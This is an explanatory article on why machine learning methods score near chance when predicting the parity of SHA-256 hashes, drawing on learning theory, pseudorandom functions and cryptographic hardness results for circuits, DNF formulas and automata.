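# Why learners are expected to score near chance on SHA-256 parity and other cryptographic functions

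## The SHA-256 parity task and the terms needed to discuss it

SHA-256 parity is a machine learning prediction task whose labels come from SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function. A hash function takes a message of almost any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody should be able to work backwards from the hash to a message. In the parity task, a learning algorithm receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 if its hash has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number. The algorithm must then label new strings. Guessing gets about half of them right. In a 2026 benchmark, every method scored about 50%, and both cryptography and learning theory give reasons to expect that result.

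Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, set thirteen tasks in which a short rule produces the labels and the learner has to recover the rule, or at least its predictions, from examples. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means picking the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples at hand.) In the SHA-256 task the input is a string x of n bits. If h₁, h₂, …, h₂₅₆ are the bits of its hash, the label is

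y(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₂₅₆) mod 2.

In the main experiments, n was 100 and each method received 200 labelled strings. Singhal and colleagues scored most methods on 10,000 new strings, but used only 100 test strings for in-context learning, where a large language model reads the examples in its prompt and answers directly. They balanced the two labels, so a program that always answers 0 scores 50%.

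The label of the message "abc" can be worked out by hand. *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*, an online table of reference outputs, gives its SHA-256 hash as eight groups of 32 bits, written in hexadecimal: ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits (b is 1011, a is 1010), and the eight groups contain 19, 17, 11, 15, 12, 17, 16 and 13 ones. The total is 120, which is even, so the label is 0, and flipping any single bit of the hash would change it to 1.

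### What SHA-256 computes

*Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publicly specifies every step of SHA-256, and the 2015 edition left the algorithm unchanged. The algorithm first pads the message by appending a single 1 bit, then some zeros, then the message's length written in 64 bits, so that the total length is a multiple of 512 bits. For example, the 24-bit message "abc" is followed by one 1, 423 zeros and the 64-bit length, which fills exactly one 512-bit block.

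Next the algorithm cuts the block into sixteen 32-bit words and expands them to sixty-four by a fixed formula. It then runs 64 rounds, each of which mixes one of these words and one of 64 constants into eight 32-bit registers, using bit rotations, addition modulo 2³² and two small logical functions. One function uses the bits of one register to choose between the bits of two others, and the other takes the majority value of three bits. After the last round the algorithm adds the registers to the values they held at the start of the block. The eight results, placed side by side, form the 256-bit hash. The algorithm processes a longer message block by block, starting each block from the result of the one before.

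SHA-256 has no key and no secret parts. Its starting values come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers, and its constants come from the cube roots of the first sixty-four. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore compute any label almost instantly, and a learner that found the rule "apply SHA-256, then take the parity" and wrote it as a program would score 100%. The only difficulty is inferring the rule from the labelled examples.

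The written definition of the task doesn't specify how a string of 100 zeros and ones is encoded as a message. The string fits into one block as raw bits, but as 100 text characters it is 800 bits long and takes two. The choice changes individual labels, but it should matter only to a learner that tries to write the rule as a program, because the program must also use the right encoding.

Designers of hash functions aim for an avalanche effect, in which flipping one input bit changes each output bit with a probability of about one half. About 128 of the 256 hash bits then change. The parity label flips when the number of changed bits is odd, which under a full avalanche also happens about half the time, so a string's label doesn't help predict the labels of the strings closest to it. Singhal and colleagues cite this effect as the reason simple rules based on a few digits or a local pattern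 fail. The effect does rule out such rules, but it rules out less than one might think, as the next comparison shows.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse with it

Singhal and colleagues also include a separate task in their benchmark, which is to compute the parity of the *input* bits. The message "abc" has ten ones among its 24 bits, so its input parity is 0, which happens to match its hash parity. The empty message has no ones, so its input parity is also 0, but its hash has 123 ones and a parity of 1.

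Many learning methods fail on input parity, but it has a fast solution even when the learner does not know which positions count. As Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, each labelled string is a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per position for whether that position counts. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the system in polynomial time. Slightly more than n random examples are normally enough to determine the answer.

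Servedio extends the same trick to sums of products of input bits, as long as each product involves only a few of them. For example, in the rule x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + …, modulo 2, flipping x₁ changes the label when x₂ is 1 but not when x₂ is 0, so flipping any one bit changes the label on exactly half of all inputs. A one-bit label can't have a better avalanche effect, yet the rule is still easy to learn. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore not enough to make SHA-256 parity hard.

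The other two problems, the classical attacks on a hash function, are finding a message that has a given hash (a preimage) and finding two different messages with the same hash (a collision). NIST calls both computationally infeasible for its approved algorithms. The parity task differs from both because the learner already has the input and has to predict a single bit derived from the output.

However, a hash function's output parity can be predictable even when preimages and collisions are hard to find. Any hash function H that resists both attacks can be turned into a new one, G, which outputs H(x) followed by one extra bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. The extra bit depends only on H(x), so a preimage or a collision for G is also one for H. G is therefore as secure as H in both respects, yet its output parity is always 0. Nobody has suggested that SHA-256 has such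 a flaw, but ruling it out requires a stronger assumption than the two properties in the standard.

### Learning from examples

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples a learner was trained on, and test accuracy is the share on fresh examples from the same source. Only test accuracy shows whether what the learner has learned applies to new examples. A learner can have perfect training accuracy and near-chance test accuracy. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 examples of a different task, the parity of ten unknown positions in a 100-bit string. It reached 100% on the training examples and 50.7% on new ones.

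The standard theory of when learning succeeds is the PAC model (probably approximately correct), which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It starts from a family of possible target functions, also called a concept class. One member f of the family labels the examples, and the learner does not know which. The examples x come independently from some probability distribution D. From them the learner produces a predictor h, and it succeeds if

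Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

for a fresh x drawn from D. It has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, because any learner can be unlucky in its examples. Here ε is the error that one is willing to tolerate and δ the risk of failure. In Valiant's basic version the learner must manage this for every f in the family and every distribution D. There are variants that fix the distribution, typically to uniformly random strings, and variants that allow membership queries, in which the learner picks an input and receives its label.

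An efficient learner runs in time at most polynomial in the input length n. Servedio stresses that the predictor must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise the learner could defer all the computation to it. An improper learner may output any such predictor, even one that looks nothing like the members of the family. The results relevant to neural networks are those that rule out improper learners, because nobody expects a trained network to contain a recognizable copy of the target.

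SHA-256 parity is a single function, and any single function is trivially learnable in the PAC sense. Here, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs "SHA-256, then parity" succeeds every time. Hardness theorems therefore concern families of functions, in which one member is chosen at random and hidden from the learner. Applying them to one fixed public function requires a further assumption about how real learners behave.

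A strong learner can reach any accuracy short of 100%, given enough examples and time. A weak learner only has to beat guessing by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed polynomial in n, for example with an accuracy of 50% plus 1/n. Boosting turns weak learners into strong ones by running them repeatedly on reweighted examples, but it needs a weak learner that works on every distribution. Servedio notes that such guarantees can fail when the distribution is fixed to the uniform one. For SHA-256 parity, even weak learning is expected to be out of reach.

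The number of examples is a separate matter from computing time, and most of the subject turns on the gap between them. Suppose the learner could try every program of up to L characters, in order of length, and keep the first that fits all m examples. If some program of L characters computes the target, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the program it keeps is at most

(L log |Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m,

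where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet and the logarithms are natural. Singhal and colleagues prove this as a version of a textbook bound. A Python program that calls a library's SHA-256 routine and takes the parity fits into 100 characters. With an alphabet of 128 characters and δ at 1%, the numerator comes to about 500, so 5,000 examples would bring the error down to 10%. (At the benchmark's 200 examples the bound exceeds 1 and promises nothing.)

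A learner could in principle get enough data, but it would have to search through about 5 × 10²¹⁰ strings of 100 characters, which no computer will ever finish. For parities of the input bits, Gaussian elimination makes this search unnecessary. No such shortcut is known for families in general, and for some there are good reasons to think none exists.

### The cryptographic terms

Cryptographers measure success by advantage, which for a predictor of balanced labels is how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. An advantage is *negligible* if, as some length n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. No polynomial number of repetitions can turn a negligible advantage into a useful one. Strictly, the term applies only when n can grow, and SHA-256 has a fixed output of 256 bits. For a fixed function, people instead state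 concrete figures, such as the number of steps in the best known attack.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert. More exactly, any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding x or any other input with the same output. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. A one-way function can still have an output parity that is easy to predict. For example, the function G above is as hard to invert as H, but its output parity is always 0.

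A *pseudorandom function*, or PRF, is much closer to what the parity task requires. It is a family of easily computed functions, one for each value of a key. A key is chosen at random and kept secret, and an efficient algorithm, called the distinguisher, requests outputs on inputs of its choice. Half the time the outputs come from the keyed function and half the time from a truly random one, and the distinguisher has to tell which. The family is a PRF if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage over guessing. A *weak* PRF is only guaranteed to meet this standard when the inputs are random rather than chosen by the distinguisher, which is also how the learner receives examples in the benchmark. An algorithm that learned to predict a PRF could be used to distinguish it from a random function, and the hardness proofs rely on this.

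A truly random function with one-bit outputs is like a table with one row per input, each filled in by a fair coin toss. For 100-bit inputs, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. Seeing 200 of them, or 200 billion, reveals nothing about the rest, regardless of computing power.

SHA-256 on its own cannot be a PRF because it has no key, so a distinguisher could compute the hash and compare. People instead idealize it as a *random oracle*, an imaginary public hash function that anyone, including a learner, can query, and whose output on each new input is an independent random string. If SHA-256 were a random oracle, the parity of a new string's hash would be a fair coin toss, and any learner that did not query the oracle on the test strings would have an expected accuracy of exactly 50%. No function with a short program is literally a random oracle, and how closely SHA-256 resembles one has to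 be judged from evidence.

### How far from 50% chance alone can take a score

A method that guesses will rarely score exactly 50.0%. If each of N test answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of the measured accuracy (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/N). Near p = 50% this is about 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points for 100 test strings and 0.5 points for 10,000.

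About 95% of guessers score within two standard errors of 50%, which means between 49% and 51% on the 10,000-string test and between 40% and 60% on the 100-string test. A score of 54% would be unremarkable on the smaller test, but on the larger one it would be eight standard errors above chance and would need an explanation.

The same formula gives the number of test strings needed to detect a given advantage. For a true advantage of one percentage point to be two standard errors above chance, the test needs 10,000 strings, and for a tenth of a point it needs a million. An advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require about 2²⁰⁰ test strings, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits that exist.

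## Proofs from pseudorandom functions

An efficient learner that predicted a pseudorandom function better than chance could be used to distinguish it from a truly random function, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do. The full proof adds little to this argument, but it shows how far above chance a learner could still score.

### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the argument in its usual form as part of a survey of learning theory and its links to cryptography. Take an efficient learner, and a keyed family F of functions that turn n-bit strings into single bits. A distinguisher can request values of an unknown function g, which is either a member of F with a random secret key or a truly random function. It does three things:

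1. It picks m random inputs, requests g's value on each, and trains the learner on these m examples.
2. It picks one more random input x, requests g(x), and has the learner predict it.
3. It answers "pseudorandom" if the prediction is right and "random" if it is wrong.

Suppose g is truly random. If x is one of the m training inputs, the learner may have stored the answer, and then it is right every time. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the probability p of such a repeat is at most m/2ⁿ. If x is new, g(x) is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the training data, and any prediction is right half the time. The learner's accuracy is therefore at most

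p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2 ≤ 1/2 + m/2ⁿ⁺¹.

Now suppose g comes from F. The distinguisher answers "pseudorandom" exactly as often as the learner is right. Its advantage here is the gap between how often it gives that answer for F and how often it gives it for a random function. (This is twice its margin over 50% in the guessing game, where each case comes up half the time.) So the learner's accuracy on a member of F with a random key is at most

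1/2 + m/2ⁿ⁺¹ + the distinguisher's advantage.

The distinguisher runs the learner and adds only m + 1 requests and one comparison, so it is efficient whenever the learner is. If the learner is efficient and F is a pseudorandom function, the last term is therefore negligible.

None of the three steps depends on how the learner works, so the result also covers improper learners. The learner can be a neural network trained by gradient descent, a decision tree, a large language model that reads the examples in its prompt, or a method not yet invented. It only has to train and predict in polynomial time, and the key has to be independent of anything built into it.

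The middle term is the contribution of memorization. With 100,000 examples and 100-bit inputs, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is too small for any test to detect. With 20-bit inputs it is substantial, because there are only 1,048,576 of them, and the bound comes to 54.8%. A learner that just stores random examples does slightly worse, because some of its 100,000 draws coincide. They cover about 95,400 different inputs, or 9.1% of the total, so its accuracy is about 54.5%. On a test of 10,000 strings, that would be nine standard errors above chance, even though the learner has learned nothing about the rule. Removing the training inputs from the test set removes the term.

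The bound also excludes weak learning. A distinguisher built from a weak learner would have nearly as large an advantage as the learner, which is far more than negligible, so the proof doesn't need boosting.

The accuracy in the bound is an average over keys, but Servedio's version of the argument also covers a learner that does well on only a few of them. In this version, the distinguisher estimates the predictor's accuracy on a fresh sample. For example, a learner might reach 55% accuracy on one key in a thousand and 50% on all the others. The distinguisher tests the predictor on 10,000 new strings and outputs "pseudorandom" if it scores above 52.5%. With a truly random function, the predictor scores that high, five standard errors above chance, less than once in 100,000 runs. With F, it does so about once in a thousand runs, and a gap of 0.001 that persisted as n grew would show that F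 is not pseudorandom.

### The parity of a long output

The argument so far applies to functions with one-bit outputs, but a SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, and the task is to predict their parity. If a keyed family F with 256-bit outputs is a pseudorandom function, then the parity of its output is a one-bit pseudorandom function, with no loss of security.

The parity of a truly random function with 256-bit outputs is a truly random one-bit function. The 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs fall into pairs that differ only in the last bit, and each pair has one member with even parity and one with odd. The parity of a random output is therefore equally likely to be even or odd. Since outputs on different inputs are independent, so are their parities.

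Next, suppose some distinguisher D could tell the parity of F from a random one-bit function. An algorithm could then use D to distinguish F itself from a random function with 256-bit outputs. Whenever D requests a value, the algorithm requests the full 256-bit output and passes its parity to D. If the outputs come from F, D receives the parity of F, and if they come from a random function, D receives random bits. The algorithm therefore has exactly D's advantage, and its only extra work is adding up 256 bits per request. So the accuracy bound above applies unchanged to the parity task, with the advantage against F as its last term.

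The pseudorandomness assumption rules out functions like the hash G from the previous section, which is hard to invert but always has even parity. A keyed family whose outputs always had even parity would fail as a pseudorandom function after 20 requests, because a truly random function gives 20 outputs with even parity in a row only about once in a million times.

Unpredictable parity is a weaker property than pseudorandomness, so a function could fail to be pseudorandom and still have unpredictable parity. For example, a family could have 255 output bits that are always 0 and a last bit that comes from a one-bit pseudorandom function. Anyone can see that its outputs aren't random, but nobody can predict their parity, because it equals the last bit.

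### Building a pseudorandom function

It is not obvious that pseudorandom functions exist, because a short key has to determine a whole table of values that no efficient test can tell from random ones. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build them from a simpler object, a *pseudorandom generator*. This is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which no efficient test can tell from a random string of the same length.

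Let the generator G turn a k-bit seed s into 2k bits. (This G has nothing to do with the hash above.) Write G₀(s) for the left half of the result and G₁(s) for the right half. The key of the new function is a seed s, and each bit of the input decides which half to keep. On the input 011, for example, the function's value is

G₁(G₁(G₀(s))).

The computation expands s and keeps the left half, then twice expands the result and keeps the right half. This follows a path down a binary tree with the key at the root and the function's values at the leaves. With 128-bit keys and inputs, the tree has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ leaves, but reaching any one takes only 128 calls to G.

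The security proof replaces the tree with random strings, one level at a time. In version i, the nodes on level i hold independent random strings and G computes everything below them. Version 0, where only the root is random, is the real construction. In version k all the leaves are random, so it is a truly random function. If a test can tell version 0 from version k with some advantage, it must tell some two neighboring versions apart with at least 1/k of that advantage. Neighboring versions differ only in whether the pairs of strings on one level come from G or are truly random, so the test could be used to distinguish G's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that G is pseudorandom. A level can have an enormous number of nodes, but a test that makes q requests reaches at most q of them, and the proof fills in only those.

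Goldreich and colleagues needed only a polynomial loss. The loss is a factor of k from the levels, multiplied by up to q from swapping the pairs on each level one by one. With 128 levels and the 100,001 requests needed for a learner with 100,000 examples, the product is about 13 million, or just under 2²⁴. If no feasible test had an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against one output of G, a learner could predict the parity of the function's output with an accuracy of at most about 50% plus 2⁻⁵⁶, a margin too small to use.

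Goldreich and colleagues built the generator from one-way functions that are also one-to-one, using a method due to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Servedio reports that later work removed the one-to-one requirement, so any one-way function is enough. Conversely, breaking every one-way function would break every pseudorandom function, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. If multiplying large primes is hard to reverse, then there are functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

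Valiant (1984) drew this conclusion in *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that introduced the PAC model, writing in the abstract that algorithmic complexity "appears to set serious limits" on which concepts machines can learn. Servedio recounts that the paper cited pseudorandom functions, which were then new, as an example of a family whose members a learner could identify from polynomially many examples, but not in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, state the consequence for circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p, no efficient learner can learn the class of all circuits with at most p(n) gates, no matter how it represents its predictions.

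### Choosing the inputs, and having unlimited time

Letting a learner choose its own training inputs, for example by changing one bit at a time and watching the label, doesn't help it predict a pseudorandom function. The definition allows the distinguisher to choose its inputs, so it can pass the learner's membership queries on to g and return the answers. The bound stays the same as long as m includes the queries and the test input is drawn after the last of them.

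Membership queries do matter for a weak pseudorandom function, because its guarantee covers only random inputs. Blum, Furst and colleagues give an example in their 1993 paper *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*. For inputs of 1,024 bits, their function uses two secret, non-overlapping sets of ten positions. The label is the parity of the bits in the first set, flipped if most of the bits in the second set are ones. Blum and colleagues knew of no method that could predict such labels even slightly better than chance from random examples, and thought that one would need "profoundly new ideas". The problem is easy with queries. The learner flips single bits of a few random strings until it has found the 20 positions that affect the label, then requests the label for each of their 2²⁰ settings, about a million requests.

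A learner with unlimited computing time, however, can learn any pseudorandom function. A family with k-bit keys has at most 2ᵏ members, so the learner can try every key until one fits all the examples. If a wrong key matches each random label with probability one half, the expected number of wrong keys that survive m examples is below 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ, so slightly more examples than the key has bits are normally enough to identify the right key. For families with nearly identical members, the previous section's bound for short programs that fit the data still gives a guarantee, with keys in place of programs. For a 128-bit key, with ε and δ both at 1%, the bound requires about 9,300 examples, a very small dataset by current standards. But trying every key at 10¹⁸ keys per second would take about ten trillion years.

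The labels of a pseudorandom function, unlike those of a truly random one, contain enough information to predict the rest, and the learner fails only because it can't extract that information in time. More data won't solve this, because the bound holds for any polynomial number of examples and the only term that grows with m is the one for memorization.

### From hard learning problems back to cryptography

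Pseudorandom functions make learning hard. Blum and colleagues showed that, conversely, hard learning problems can be used to make pseudorandom functions, provided that the problems are hard in the right sense.

Their generator uses part of its random seed to select a function f from the hard family and the rest as m random inputs. It outputs the inputs followed by their one-bit labels under f. If selecting f takes 128 bits and there are 200 inputs of 100 bits each, the seed has 20,128 bits and the output has 20,200. The gain is only 72 bits, but known methods can increase it.

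Suppose that some test could tell this output from random bits with advantage ε. The inputs are random in either case, so only the labels differ. If the m labels are replaced with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the last, some single replacement must change the test's behavior by at least ε/m. The test can then be used to predict f on a new input. The predictor puts the new input at the position of that replacement, with true labels before it and coin tosses after it. It runs the test once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, and chooses whichever value makes the data look more like real labels. Goldberg and colleagues give the resulting accuracy as at least 1/2 + ε/(2m). For ε = 0.1 and 200 examples that is 50.025%. Weak learning only requires a margin over chance that shrinks no faster than polynomially, so if the family resists weak learning, no such test exists.

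Blum and colleagues also explain why the hardness has to hold on average. In the PAC model, a family counts as hard if every efficient learner fails on some of its members. A learner might fail only when n is odd, or only on a few scattered functions, and a cipher secure for only a few keys is useless. They therefore used a model in which a fixed random process selects the target function and the learner is judged by its average success over that process.

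They turned the same hardness into an encryption scheme in which the secret key is the function f. To send a bit, the sender picks random inputs until f labels one with that bit, then transmits that input. The recipient decrypts it by computing f. For an eavesdropper, reading the message bits better than chance is the same problem as weakly learning f. If the eavesdropper can also have chosen transmissions decrypted, it is the same problem as weakly learning f with membership queries.

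Feeding the generator of Blum and colleagues into the tree construction gives a pseudorandom function, which completes a circle. Families that are hard to predict on average exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do. (There is one technical wrinkle. Cryptographers want security at every large input length, and the failure of a learning algorithm may guarantee it only at infinitely many.)

An individual function family can, however, be hard to learn without being pseudorandom. Suppose a pseudorandom function is changed so that its value on the all-zeros input is 0 for every key. It is still just as hard to predict on random inputs, but a distinguisher can detect the change by querying the all-zeros input. Goldreich and colleagues had already identified a form of learning that is exactly equivalent to pseudorandomness. In their test, an algorithm queries the function, chooses a new input,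 and then has to tell the function's true value there from a random string. They proved that a family withstands this test if and only if it withstands every efficient test.

A larger gap remains for PAC learning, where the learner has to succeed on every member of a class. If there were no pseudorandom functions, the results above would give an algorithm that predicts a randomly selected member but could still fail on particular ones. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) closed the gap in a modified setting, where the learner uses membership queries, may take sub-exponential time, and can be a separately designed circuit for each input length. For most standard types of circuit, the paper proved that either polynomial-size circuits of that type can compute pseudorandom functions that resist sub-exponential attacks,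 or all polynomial-size circuits of that type are learnable in this setting, but not both.

Their proof builds on a result about the memory term. A learner that queries 2ⁿ/n inputs and stores the answers beats guessing by 1/(2n) on any function. Oliveira and Santhanam showed that, for these circuit types, any learner that gets a comparable margin in noticeably less time can be converted into one that reaches high accuracy in sub-exponential time.

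As of October 2026, nobody had shown that PAC learning of general circuits would be easy if all pseudorandom functions were breakable. Goldberg and colleagues write that this converse of Valiant's observation "remains unknown" in the ordinary PAC setting, but they describe a variant with an exact equivalence. In this variant, the learner also receives the program that generates the labelled examples. The program may produce each input and its label together from hidden random bits, so having it doesn't necessarily let the learner compute the label from the input. Learning in this variant is possible for all efficiently generated data if and only if a certain generalized kind of one-way function does not exist.

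### The conditions on the guarantee

For now, these proofs have to assume that pseudorandom functions exist, which no one has proved. Servedio points out that if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, a learner could efficiently find a small circuit that fits its examples. Every family of small circuits would then be learnable. A proof that pseudorandom functions are unlearnable, without assumptions, would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. But proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that pseudorandom functions exist. Goldberg and colleagues discuss a scenario that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named Pessiland, in which some problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions don't exist, so every candidate pseudorandom function would be predictable.

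The guarantee is also asymptotic. A pseudorandom function redefined to output 0 for all inputs of up to 1,000 bits would still satisfy the definition, since only large n counts, so the theorem alone implies nothing about 100-bit strings. The accuracy bound itself holds for every n, m and learner, and only the claim that its last term is small is asymptotic. For a specific cipher or keyed hash, one can replace that term with a concrete estimate, which comes from years of failed attacks rather than a theorem. If nothing that runs in 2⁸⁰ steps has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, then no learner that fits within those steps can predict the output parity with an accuracy above 50% by more than 2⁻⁴⁰ plus the memory term.

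Finally, the proofs concern a family of functions with a random key that the learner doesn't have. They rule out a learner that works for every small circuit, since small circuits include the hard family, but they don't rule out learning the many other small circuits. Goldberg and colleagues note that the practical success of machine learning is consistent with the theory because nobody has shown that the methods in use work for arbitrary circuits. The proofs also don't apply to a member of the family whose key is public. SHA-256 has no key, so extending the result to it takes a separate argument.

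## How simple a hard-to-learn family can be

Pseudorandom functions make the class of all small circuits unlearnable, but that class is very broad, so researchers have studied narrower ones to see how simple a family can be and still have no efficient learner. Under well-studied assumptions, neural networks with two hidden layers and logical formulas with only a few terms are both hard to learn efficiently. SHA-256, with its 64 rounds of mixing, is far more complicated than either.

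All the hardness results in this section cover improper learners, which may output any predictor, so none of them rests on P ≠ NP alone. Daniely and Vardi (2021) explain in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that it is difficult to link such a learner to an NP-hard problem. All the known hardness results for improper learners use assumptions from cryptography or about the difficulty of typical instances.

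### Learning to decrypt

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption to show that simple classes can be hard to learn. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. An eavesdropper can pick random messages, encrypt them, and label each ciphertext with one bit of its message. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. A learner that predicted the labels of new ciphertexts would be decrypting that bit without the secret key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can learn a class that contains its decryption functions.

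The hardness result is stronger when decryption is simpler. In the RSA system, the public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Encryption turns a message m into mᵉ modulo N, and decryption raises the ciphertext c to a secret exponent d, modulo N. Decryption takes a long chain of multiplications, each of which needs the previous result. Kearns and Valiant moved most of this work into the input by having each example list c, c², c⁴, c⁸ and so on, modulo N, instead of c alone. Anyone can compute these powers from c. Decryption then only has to multiply the powers that match the 1s in the binary form of d.

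For example, take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 5 becomes 26, because 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. The learner's input is the list 26, 16, 25, which holds the remainders of 26, 26² and 26⁴, and the label is 1 because 5 is odd. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the secret key selects all three numbers, and their product, 10,400, leaves a remainder of 5.

Boolean formulas of polynomial size (expressions built from AND, OR and NOT) can multiply such a list. So can constant-depth threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. So neither class is learnable if RSA is secure. The theorem also rules out weak learners, because predicting the last bit of an RSA message slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. Kearns and Valiant extended the result to finite automata, which read the input once from left to right and store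 only their current state, one of a limited number. An automaton can do the same computation if the input repeats the list many times. The results also hold if factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4) is hard.

Quantum computers could factor large numbers efficiently, so these results don't exclude quantum learners. No efficient quantum algorithm is known for lattice problems in general. A lattice is a regular grid of points, consisting of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and finding its shortest nonzero vector seems very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Daniely and Vardi report that Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used this problem in 2006 to show that intersections of half-spaces are hard to learn. A half-space is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and an intersection is the set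 of inputs that meet several such conditions at once. The result needs nᵋ half-spaces for some constant ε above 0, such as √n.

### Why the input distribution matters

The inputs in the RSA argument are lists of successive squares, which look nothing like random strings. Its conclusion is distribution-free, meaning that no efficient learner succeeds on every input distribution, though one could still work well on uniformly random strings. Hardness on uniform inputs is a stronger statement because it excludes even learners designed for that one distribution. This stronger statement is the relevant one for SHA-256 parity because the benchmark draws its strings at random.

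A function family can be easy to predict on uniformly random inputs but hard to predict on others. Suppose a keyed function on 200-bit strings applies a pseudorandom function to the last 100 bits if the first 100 are all 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. On uniformly random strings, always answering 0 is wrong less than once in 2¹⁰⁰ cases. On strings that start with 100 zeros, the family is as hard to predict as the pseudorandom function.

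There is also a gap for DNF formulas, a natural family. These are ORs of ANDs, such as (x₁ AND NOT x₄) OR (x₂ AND x₃), and each AND is called a term. For polynomial-size DNF formulas and arbitrary distributions, the best algorithm that Daniely and Vardi cite takes time about 2 to the power n^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For uniform inputs, *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) cites a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, and a polynomial-time one if the learner can make membership queries. Quasi-polynomial time means something like n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. At n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

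In 1993, Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan found a quasi-polynomial algorithm that learns, on uniform inputs, the much larger class of polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, one for each set of input positions. For these circuits, almost all the weight falls on small sets. The learner estimates each small set's weight from how often its parity agrees with the labels, then predicts with the weighted sum. For 100-bit inputs, there are about 79 million sets of up to five positions. The sets that matter grow slowly with n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial instead of polynomial.

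Therefore, no pseudorandom function made of such circuits can resist an attacker with quasi-polynomial time. But in the same year Michael Kharitonov showed that polynomial time is probably not enough to learn them. If factoring random Blum integers is hard in a relatively strong sense, circuits of some sufficiently large constant depth are hard to learn on uniform inputs. The two results are compatible because these circuits can evaluate a pseudorandom function only if its key is very short, with length polynomial in log n. Trying all the keys then takes quasi-polynomial time, and Kharitonov has to assume that nothing much faster works even on such small instances.

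A class of circuits seems to become too hard for this algorithm once threshold gates are allowed. Arunachalam and colleagues showed that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn on uniform inputs, even for quantum learners with membership queries, if a problem called ring-LWE is hard. Ring-LWE is a variant of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors. For example, one equation might be 3s₁ + 14s₂ ≈ 52 (mod 97), when the true value is 51. Gaussian elimination solves parities easily but fails here because it combines equations, which makes the errors add up. Ring-LWE arranges the coefficients in an algebraic pattern, so that a short list of numbers can represent a whole table. This makes encryption more efficient but also gives an attacker more structure to exploit.

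### A few terms, or a few layers

Daniely and Vardi based their results on local pseudorandom generators. These stretch an n-bit seed to nˢ bits, for some constant s above 1, and each output bit depends on only a constant number k of seed bits. The positions of those k bits are random and public, and only the seed is secret. In one candidate generator, each output bit is the parity of some of its k bits, flipped if most of the others are ones. The function of Blum and colleagues in the previous section has the same form, but its positions are secret and its bits are public.

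In the learning problem, each input lists the positions of the k seed bits used to compute one output bit, and the label is that output bit. The secret seed determines the target function. With a suitable encoding of the positions, the target is a DNF formula with at most 2ᵏ terms, one for each pattern of k bits that produces a 1. A learner that could predict new labels could also predict further bits of the generator's output.

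The required k depends on how many examples the learner uses, so Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n, no matter how slowly. This result could hardly be extended to fewer terms, because Valiant had already shown in 1984 that DNF formulas with any fixed number of terms are efficiently learnable. The assumption is also fairly modest because it allows efficient tests to distinguish the generator's output from random bits with an advantage of up to 1/3, while cryptographers usually require the advantage to be negligible.

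These DNF results are distribution-free, but the same assumption also implies that finite automata and depth-3 AND/OR circuits are hard to learn even weakly on uniform inputs. Leonard Pitt asked in 1989 whether automata are learnable on uniform inputs, and the question had stayed open for more than thirty years.

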